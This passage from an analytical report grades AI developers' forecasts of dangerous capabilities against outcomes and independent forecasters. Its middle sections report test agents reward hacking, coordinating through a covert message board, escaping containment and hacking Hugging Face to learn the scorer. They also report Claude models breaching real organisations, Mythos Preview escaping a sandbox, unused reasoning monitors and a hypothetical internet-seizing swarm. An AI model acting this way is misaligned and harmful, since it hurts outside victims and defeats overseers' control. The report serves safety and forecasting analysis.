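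Developers have good reasons to revise their threshold definitions. Anthropic warned in 2023 that its guesses about the higher levels would probably bear little resemblance to the final version. A grader doesn't need to decide whether a change was honest. The fair procedure is to archive the definition in force when the speaker made the forecast, grade against it, and also report the result under the new definition. If the company stops publishing the results that the old definition requires and no outsider can test the model, the grader should mark the forecast "cannot be graded" and note that the change of definition was the cause.

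The ASL-3 forecast remains valid under this procedure because Anthropic activated the safeguards for Opus 4 under the weapons criterion, which every version of the policy included. The test for autonomy did change in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarises the new ASL-3 as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or autonomous research.

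The models a threshold covers can change even when its wording stays the same. Anthropic's 2023 policy measured risk relative to other sources of help, so a model could drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if society's defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. Anthropic sensibly excluded rivals' language models from this comparison, since otherwise each company could excuse its own model by pointing to another's.

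The consequences of reaching a capability threshold can change too. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. Its 2026 policy dropped that promise for cases where it has no significant lead over its competitors. If declaring that a model has reached a threshold could halt a company's work, the declaration is stronger evidence that the company believes it.

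### Grading the timing and the ability separately

A threshold forecast needs one grade for whether the developer declared that a model had reached the threshold at the time it had predicted, and another for whether evidence from outside the company showed that the model had the capability.

The second grade for Opus 4 depends on how strictly one reads ASL-3. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that an ASL-3 model could let an unskilled person do what now takes a doctorate in virology, which would raise the number of people able to do such work from tens of thousands to tens of millions. The Active Site trial found nothing close to that. OpenAI's standard for High is much lower, requiring only "meaningful" help, and the trial was too small to rule that out.

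The outside evidence for Astra's designation is stronger but incomplete. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that OpenAI's agents could enter one real company's systems, but not that Astra could enter many well-defended critical systems.

| Forecast or statement | Declaration | Timing | Ability, on outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023: the next generation might reach ASL-3 | None for Claude 3 | Not borne out, though Anthropic called it only a risk | Not borne out |
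| Amodei, spring 2024: ASL-3 in 2024 or 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025, as a precaution | Borne out | Not borne out on Amodei's own description |
| Amodei, spring 2024: ASL-4 between 2025 and 2028 | None | Still open | Still open, but the definition has changed |
| OpenAI, June 2025: upcoming models will be High in biology | ChatGPT Agent, July 2025, as a precaution | Borne out | Cannot be graded, because "meaningful" help has no stated size |
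| OpenAI, December 2025: new models may be High in cybersecurity | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026, as a precaution | Borne out | Cannot be graded, because the outside evidence concerns other systems |
| OpenAI, August 2026: cannot rule out Critical in cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Cannot be graded, because OpenAI gave no date | Partly borne out |

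## Warnings that AI agents would act outside their instructions

Developers have warned for years that AI might escape human control, but they rarely said when. In 2023 Amodei and Altman signed a statement, quoted in The Korea Times, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement includes neither a date nor an explanation of how AI would cause extinction. In his Senate testimony that July, Amodei treated the danger from autonomous AI as a longer-term risk, separate from the biological one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he wrote that serious risks from AI autonomy might not be far behind, again without a date. He came closest to giving one in 2024, when he forecast that ASL-4 could arrive between 2025 and 2028. He defined ASL-4 partly by how close a model comes to surviving on its own.

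Without deadlines, even a hit earns little credit for timing. The warnings contain four claims of increasing severity, each of which needs its own test:

- **Unrequested harmful action.** AI agents break into or damage an outsider's system that nobody told them to attack.
- **Evasion of containment.** Agents get past a technical barrier that their developer set up to confine them.
- **Lasting loss of control.** Agents keep running for at least a month after their developer starts trying to stop them.
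- **Catastrophe.** Agents outside human control cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, the measure Anthropic used in 2023.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the July break-in happened. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text called a flag. The agents had no permission to use the internet or contact each other, but they could install software through Artifactory, a service on OpenAI's network.

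On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent used the service to reach the internet. In early July, heavy agent activity crashed Artifactory, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. By 8 July, agents in a new round of tests had created another message board by writing messages as directory names. Two days later, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials publicly exposed online. On 11 July, agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

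In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The harm was small by comparison. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one and obtained limited private data. They also broke into a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

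The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on their test. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use could not produce the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, but those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

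Agents often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task, and a few refused to take part in the attack. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90 per cent quickly joined in.

The incident meets the tests for unrequested harmful action and evasion of containment. The independent report is limited because OpenAI chose the period it covered and could redact it. The investigators also had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. But Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, so the basic facts do not depend on OpenAI's account.

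### Breaches at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six (about one in 23,500) in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each at a different organisation. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions.

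These cases are weaker evidence for the warnings than the attack on Hugging Face, because the models caused harm that nobody wanted mostly by following their instructions in the wrong place. Anthropic had told them to break into a fictional target, and Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* says the models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the incidents to misconfigured test environments.

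The Korea Times reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, in which a model found ways around another company's security. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, had cautioned that two companies' disclosures did not establish an industry pattern. A third company's disclosure makes a pattern more likely, but the number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic, for example, did not find its earliest breach, from April, until July.

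Signs of this behaviour had appeared before the summer. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) examines the system card that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Earlier versions of the model had escaped from a restricted environment and posted about the exploit on public websites. When asked to end one job, the model had also shut down others. Anthropic still rated the risk of significant harm from the model's misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

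A register should include that reassurance alongside the warnings. The summer's breaches do not refute it, because they did little damage and Mythos Preview was not among the models Anthropic named. But by April at least one developer had concrete evidence that models could evade containment and had published it in the system card.

### Human error or model behaviour?

Some specialists blame people for the July attack. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the attack an example of negligence.

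By OpenAI's own account, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI also had monitors that automatically read agents' reasoning, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

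The two explanations are compatible. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) draws on a method of accident investigation that separates an unsafe act from the conditions that made it possible. By that method, lax security was a condition and the attack was the unsafe act. OpenAI similarly called the incident a failure of alignment (getting models to do what people intend) as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Misra's point also fits the warnings, which were in large part about systems that do what their training rewarded instead of what people asked. OpenAI found that complex cheating had increased during training and that the training had reinforced it.

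The disagreement matters more for predicting the next incident. After the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it normally uses for ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. That is good evidence that ordinary precautions work. But if 2 per cent of 20,000 agents would break into other systems without those precautions and 0.02 per cent would with them, the precautions would reduce the number from 400 to four. In July one agent started the main message board and one found the credentials, so a few agents may be enough to cause another incident if they can recruit others.

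### When the warner's own system confirms the warning

AI developers can help cause the events they warn about, unlike meteorologists forecasting a tornado. OpenAI trained the agents that attacked Hugging Face, chose their test and ran them with reduced safeguards. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, Newport argues that the hazard comes from agents that run for days with dangerous tools and no supervision, a narrow type of system that the companies are choosing to build.

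The forecast was still correct, because the grades are based on whether the event happened, and it did. Credit is separate from correctness, because forecasters earn it by telling people something they could not easily have found out or prevented themselves. When a developer warns about its own product, the people best placed to act on the warning work for the developer.

The warning can even count against the company, because it makes the missing precaution harder to excuse. Suppose, using invented figures, that extending the existing monitors to these tests would have cost $1 million and prevented 80 per cent of the damage from a $100 million incident. Under the rule p > C/(rL), the extension would have been worthwhile if the chance of such an incident was above 1.25 per cent. A developer that has publicly warned about losing control of AI can hardly say that it thought the chance was lower.

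None of this implies that OpenAI staged the attack. It missed the signs for weeks, and it says the response caused significant costs and delays to its research. But the register should record who controlled each outcome. Amodei deserves more credit than OpenAI for the Hugging Face case because he had no control over those agents, though he deserves less for the three break-ins by his own company's models.

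### Could a swarm take over the internet?

Amodei drew on the Hugging Face attack for his September 2026 warning. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes the passage at length. He worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm with greater capabilities but similar misalignment "could be capable" of seizing the whole internet through a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked machines. He says this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

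The essay forecasts what a misaligned swarm would be able to do, so better safeguards at Anthropic or OpenAI would not void the forecast. Press summaries made it conditional, saying that agents might take over the internet unless companies did more about safeguards. In the essay's full wording, the phrase about missing guardrails applies to how much worse the damage would become afterwards.

*Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) dates the essay to 12 September 2026. The window therefore runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027, and graders should use the later date as the deadline. Under the rule for "could", the forecast counts as a probability of 10 to 60 per cent.

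The phrase "take over the entire internet" needs a definition. In Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify asks what taking over "means operationally". Nobody could control every connected device, so the criteria below require less than that.

| Claim, due 12 September 2027 | Borne out if | Partly borne out if |
|---|---|---|
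| **Capability.** A swarm could take over the internet | In an outside evaluator's test, agents without human direction seize at least half the machines on a varied, actively defended network and still hold them after 30 days | They do so on a network without active defenders |
| **Occurrence.** A swarm does take it over | Agents that nobody told to attack control equipment on major networks in most countries for 30 days | They hold a smaller botnet for 30 days and cause at least $1 billion in damage |

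Amodei made only the first claim. If no takeover happens by September 2027, that will not show he was wrong, because a swarm may be capable of a takeover without attempting one. The capability claim cannot be graded unless a takeover occurs or someone runs a suitable test.

For the second claim, at least two organisations other than the developer should confirm that AI agents were responsible, because people may blame AI for failures that have other causes. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that after failures in November 2026 at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase, the US homeland security secretary said a technology contact suspected superintelligence was the cause. Investigators and the companies instead traced the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

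Most of the specialists reporters consulted doubted the forecast. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Misra said that the internet consists of many networks with equipment from different makers, so "there is no central switch to flip". This is a strong objection to the word "entire", but a weaker one to the possibility of a large disruption, because attackers might not need to reach every network. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that compromising a few widely used software suppliers might be enough to have a global effect.

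The other main objection is that AI agents need expensive chips, whereas an ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that this need puts a "leash" on a swarm, because a company can cut off its own model and anyone running a free one has to pay for the computing. This limit may be weaker than Lee suggests, because agents could write a conventional worm, which needs no AI model to spread once it is finished. Researchers at the company Calif have already used AI to help build a worm that could spread between WeChat accounts without anyone clicking on anything. But the agents would probably have to keep working, and so keep using chips, to maintain a botnet while defenders repair machines.

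Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told Gulf News that agents might get around this by renting or hacking outside hardware, where their developer could no longer switch them off. The July agents ran commands on other companies' servers, but OpenAI could still stop them by ending its tests. An agent that got its own model running on outside hardware before March 2027 would be the best early evidence for Amodei's side.

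Marcus thinks people should heavily discount the warning but not ignore it. According to udn, he calls it absurd to think the whole internet is vulnerable, and finds it hard to see how a takeover could happen without extreme negligence at a laboratory. The exception for negligence is less reassuring after July than he intends.

Amodei's warning does fairly well on reasonableness because he gave a time frame and cited an incident that outsiders had investigated. But he did not explain how a swarm would get from one company's servers to the whole internet, and Greg Notch of the security company Expel criticised the forecast for leaving out such steps. The July evidence supports a warning about a larger and costlier attack much better than one about the entire internet. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an attack would not have to reach the whole internet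 to be a disaster.

| Proposition | Did developers assert it? | Grade at December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take harmful actions that nobody requested | Yes, without a date | Borne out | About 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack outside their task |
| Agents evade containment | Yes, without a date | Borne out | OpenAI's agents used unknown flaws to get past its barriers |
| People lose control of agents for at least a month | As a long-term risk | Still open | OpenAI stopped its agents once it understood what they were doing |
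| Agents outside human control cause a catastrophe | As a possibility, without a date | Still open | The damage in 2026 was small |
| A swarm could take over the internet by 12 September 2027 | Yes, by Amodei, as a worry | Still open | No published test has shown anything close to this |
| A swarm does take over the internet by then | No | Still open | Investigators found ordinary causes for the November failures |

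## Developers compared with sceptics and independent forecasters

AI developers and their critics can each point to predictions that came true. To find out who predicts better, we have to compare their answers to the same question, given at about the same date and with similar information. We also have to compare both groups with a reference forecast that takes no knowledge of AI, such as "nothing will change", because both could do worse than that.

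Cybercrime losses show why it matters which forecast a warning is compared with. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. In a survey that ended in June 2026, the median expert predicted $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Extending the growth rate of the previous three years gives about $27 billion. If losses reach that figure, a developer who warned that they would rise could claim a success, but someone who knew nothing about AI could have predicted the same total from the trend. By 2031 the same trend would reach about $87 billion, while the median expert predicted only $70 billion even with rapid progress.

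### Why the statements seldom match

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is probably the best source of forecasts to compare with the developers' claims. It regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and 1,400 members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* compares the panel's forecasts with statements by chief executives, but the two rarely concern the same outcome. In May 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. The panel's median expert predicted that white-collar employment would grow by 2 per cent by 2030, compared with 6.8 per cent if the existing trend continued. These views conflict, but they would have to be scored against different statistics.

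Forecasters' percentages can also mislead. *Introducing LEAP* at first reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the institute had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality. An expert could have answered 23 per cent while being certain that most of the panel would not choose that scenario. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out the error.

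Even people who answer the same survey may have different information. One round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. METR published a much higher figure on 8 May, so people who answered in the last few days could have seen it. A developer has a larger advantage when it forecasts its own next model, because it may already have tested an early version.

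The panel is also not fully independent of the developers, since 20 of its 76 industry members worked for five leading AI companies. But the industry members' forecasts resembled those of the economists, computer scientists and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between expert groups showed a significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. The boldest predictions may therefore be typical of chief executives but not of the industry as a whole, although people who join such a panel may be more moderate than their colleagues.

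Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. The panel's median expert gave a 5 per cent chance, assuming rapid progress, that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. These are different events, but extinction by 2036 would also count as the wider catastrophe. To be consistent, Hubinger must therefore give that catastrophe a more than 10 per cent chance too, at least twice the median expert's figure, though nobody can yet say which of them is right.

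### Forecasters against simple rules

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts predicted events related to global risks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the 38 questions with known answers. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, and there was weak evidence that it beat predicting no change, but not that it beat extending the trend.

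The "no change" forecast did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A sceptic who dismisses every predicted disaster has the same advantage.

The questions about AI progress were different, because a great deal changed. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to the results AI systems later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
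|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by 3.7 to one. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to one, but that overstates the evidence, because all four depended on how quickly the same kind of model improved.

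Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks. So neither a developer's correct predictions of test scores nor a sceptic's correct prediction about an election shows whether the developer's warnings of extinction are sound.

### The 2025 forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

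The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 27 had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute asked how likely it was that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert said 0.3 per cent.

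Participants then considered 13 scenarios in which AI had gained a particular ability. In one, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of practical questions on which OpenAI's o3 had outscored most individual experts. Under that scenario, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5 per cent, and the generalist forecasters gave similar estimates.

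The median participant expected models to reach that level only after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio tested teams of virologists, they found that o3 had matched the best team by April 2025. AI had probably also reached the threshold for long written answers about biological threats.

The experts' median estimates imply that they gave the scenario, in which a model reached the threshold by early 2026, at most a 20 per cent chance. They put the overall risk at 0.3 per cent and the risk in that scenario at 1.5 per cent, so a 20 per cent chance of the scenario would already account for all of the overall risk (0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3). This calculation treats the two medians as one person's answers, so it is only a rough guide.

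The study is also relevant to the conditions that developers attach to their warnings. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 per cent. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if models were protected against people tricking them and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove nearly 90 per cent of the added risk. This supports the general form of Amodei's Senate warning, that the danger depended on guardrails, though it rests on expert judgement rather than measurement. One version of the scenario also required the most capable models to be proprietary, but by 2026 people could freely download some capable models.

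Estimates of biological risk depend heavily on how the question is asked. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that biological risk experts in the 2022 tournament gave human extinction from an engineered pathogen a 1 per cent chance, a hundred times the superforecasters' figure. Yet the median expert expected no biological attacks killing over 100,000 people by 2050, while the superforecasters expected about 0.2. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific ways a disaster could happen. Only seven of these experts completed the final survey, so the contrast could also be due to which experts happened to respond.

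### Predicting the laboratory trial

The Active Site trial tested whether AI helped beginners with virus-related laboratory work. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of participants would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Group | Respondents | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and AI |
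|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | Between the other groups | Between the other groups |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The trial was too small to rule out that AI doubled the success rate, but large enough to show that these forecasts of success with AI were too high. If the true rate had been 27 per cent, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16 per cent, that chance would have been about 0.4 per cent.

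Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters did best and virologists worst. This ranking held in over 75 per cent of their simulated resamples, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

The virologists' forecasts look better as estimates of how much AI helps. Their median figures imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. Hong and colleagues, who ran the trial, also estimated a factor of about 1.3 when they combined the evidence from all the tasks. Dividing one median by another doesn't give a typical virologist's view of AI, and the trial's estimate was very uncertain. Still, the virologists' main mistake seems to have been overestimating beginners rather than misjudging AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for someone who has never done it.

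Three months later, 65 of the respondents learned the results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent.

The earlier median of 0.3 per cent is surprising because, when this survey began, o3 had already passed the virology threshold that experts in the other study had associated with a 1.5 per cent risk. The respondents and the definition of an outbreak differed, but a fivefold gap suggests that people react less to an AI ability once it exists than they expect to. Someone asked to imagine AI that matches top virologists may picture a world where AI is more advanced in every way. The 1.5 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate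 of the current risk, even though o3 has passed the threshold.

Respondents also predicted what a repeat of the trial would find. Their median forecast was that 7 per cent of people would succeed with AI in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. If 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, respondents would raise their estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7 per cent. A repeat with models from 2026 would show whether they had learned from the first result or overreacted to it.

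### Too slow on tests, too high on practical help

The forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would pass written tests and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. These mistakes can partly cancel out. Someone who expects expert-level AI five years later than it arrives, but greatly overestimates how much it will help attackers, may still reach a sensible estimate of the risk.

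The panel's later results support the first half of this pattern. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best score on a hard programming test would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, its underlying success rate could be from about 12 to 62 per cent. The forecast score was too low, but ability may have improved less than the actual score suggests.

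The survey under way when METR published its update asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a person. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. METR's new figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours and 6 minutes, so AI had covered most of the predicted increase with over seven months of 2026 left.

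The experts' longer-range forecast suggests why progress keeps surprising them. Their short-term forecast, a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, implies doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach eight-hour tasks around September 2027, but the median expert didn't expect this until 2030. The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, or they may not have worked out what their short-term forecast implied. The superforecasters said 2028, sooner than the experts, although in 2022 they had expected progress to come later than the experts did.

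Developers can also predict faster progress than occurs. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. That didn't happen on any ordinary reading, since months later the best model METR had measured was reliable only on software tasks of about three hours. Amodei's January 2025 prediction of AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 is still open.

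The second half of the pattern has much less evidence behind it because it rests on one trial. Most of the panel's forecasts about harm remain open. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Together, these figures imply about a 16 per cent chance by 2031.

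Some independent forecasters also expected danger early. *AI and Biological Risk* predicted that AI would be able to help novices acquire and use biological weapons by late 2025, which is close to Amodei's view. The Active Site trial counts against that forecast too, at least if it means enough help for novices to do work they otherwise couldn't.

### Sceptics under the same rules

A sceptic who says something won't happen is making a forecast, and graders should count it as wrong if the thing happens. Graders also need to separate doubts about what AI can do from doubts about what people will do with it.

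Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation in the 2024 elections. They were correct if a wave means that AI accounts for at least a quarter of recorded falsehoods, the same threshold applied to the developers. Their prediction was about harm, and they never denied that AI could produce convincing fakes. Their argument that AI doesn't make misinformation easier to distribute looks weaker after the Iranian operation of 2026.

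Kapoor also co-wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which concluded that the available scientific evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. The paper limited this claim to the studies and models of the time and recommended more rigorous tests as AI improved. Its conclusion was fair as a statement about practical help in December 2024, when the published laboratory studies were tiny, and the Active Site trial's later result was consistent with it. The paper made no forecast about later models, so o3 matching the virologists four months after it appeared doesn't refute it, and Kapoor gets no credit for predicting the trial's result.

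Gary Marcus is harder to classify because he often doubts what companies claim for their models, yet his 2023 warning to the Senate that outsiders would use AI-generated lies to affect American elections was stronger than Sam Altman's. Judged at the end of 2024, Marcus's warning was partly borne out, because foreign groups did use AI for covert campaigns but there is no sign that they reached large audiences. He dismissed the Mythos announcement as publicity, which was mainly a claim about Anthropic's motives, and British tests contradicted any suggestion that the model's abilities were ordinary. His doubts about AI agents taking over the whole internet can't be graded until September 2027.

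Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" over its report on the Chinese espionage campaign. His accusation can't be graded, because Anthropic could have wanted regulation that favoured it and still described the attack accurately.

These few statements can't show how reliable any of the four men is. Judging that would require a register of each man's predictions, including those about what AI would never be able to do, compiled under the same rules as the developers' register.

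### The closest matches

The table sets the nearest comparable claims side by side. A blank cell means that there is no comparable claim among those discussed here.

| Domain | Developer | Sceptic | Forecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 elections | Altman, 2023: AI persuasion is one of his greatest concerns | Kapoor and Narayanan: no wave of AI misinformation | | AI played a part in about 6% of recorded US falsehoods |
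| Biology: knowledge | Amodei, 2023: a substantial risk that AI fills in all the missing pieces by July 2026 | | Median respondent: AI matches a top virology team only after 2030 | o3 matched the team by April 2025, but no public test shows every step |
| Biology: practical help | OpenAI, July 2025: ChatGPT Agent could help novices | *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, December 2024: evidence does not support the concerns | Median respondent: 27% of beginners succeed with AI | 5.2% succeeded with AI and 6.6% without |
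| Cyberattacks: automation | Anthropic, November 2025: AI did 80 to 90% of the work in one campaign | Dan Tentler, November 2025: doubted that attackers could get such results | | The figure is unconfirmed, but others found largely automated attacks in 2026 |
| Internet takeover | Amodei, September 2026: a swarm could be capable of it within a year | Marcus, September 2026: absurd to think the whole internet is vulnerable | | Still open |

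A developer and a sceptic disagree about the same event at the same time only in the last two rows. The dispute over an internet takeover is still open, while later evidence on cyberattacks favours Anthropic's view of what AI could do. The sceptics did better on the elections and on practical help in biology, where the question was whether an ability would make a visible difference. Amodei was closer than the forecasters on how fast AI's biological knowledge would progress, but he was answering a different question, and his warning went further than the evidence now supports.

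Counting wins across the five rows would be a mistake, because they cover only subjects on which several people happened to speak. The forecasters also look worse than they would in a fuller comparison, because they gave numbers that could be shown to be wrong, while the developers used phrases that are hard to prove wrong, such as "could help" and "greatest concerns".

Developers could remove most of these problems by answering the panel's questions before the results are known. The FBI's total for cybercrime losses in 2026 would be a good first question. Anthropic has warned that attacks could become much more frequent and destructive, and the panel has already given figures of $25 billion and $31 billion, so Anthropic would only need to add its own.

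## Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

A developer that warns on weaker evidence will warn of more real harms, but it will also raise more false alarms. People who have heard several false alarms may ignore the next warning. Researchers call this the *cry-wolf effect*, and nearly all their evidence on it comes from natural hazards.

### What a lower threshold achieves

The *false-alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that no event follows:

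False-alarm ratio = false alarms / (false alarms + hits)

For rare events, this ratio can be high even if the forecaster is good. Suppose a valley floods on 10 days out of 10,000. A strict forecaster warns only on strong evidence, while a lenient one also warns on weaker evidence.

| Forecaster (invented figures) | Hits | Misses | False alarms | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | 4 | 20 | 77% |
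| Lenient | 9 | 1 | 200 | 96% |

The lenient forecaster warns on only 2 per cent of the days without a flood, but there are so many of those days that 96 per cent of the warnings are false.

If 80 per cent of residents act on the strict forecaster's warnings, the average resident takes shelter in 4.8 of the ten floods (0.8 × 6). The lenient forecaster protects more people as long as over 53 per cent of residents respond (0.53 × 9 ≈ 4.8). The cry-wolf effect would therefore have to cut the response by a third to cancel the lenient forecaster's advantage. This comparison leaves out the burden of 180 more needless evacuations.

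American tornado forecasters face the same choice. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that forecasters warn of about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes, and that about three in four of their warnings are false alarms. When forecasters raised their threshold for issuing a warning, they issued fewer false alarms but became more likely to miss tornadoes and gave residents less time to take cover, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

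### Laboratory experiments

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how people react when a threat they have prepared for doesn't arrive. In the experiments in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984), participants expected an electric shock and received three successive warnings before it. In the basic version, they had three minutes to protect themselves, and most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz measured both fear and protective behaviour, and considered the effects of false alarms fairly strong and reliable. But his volunteers had little to go on except the warnings, whereas people at home can look at the sky or ask a neighbour.

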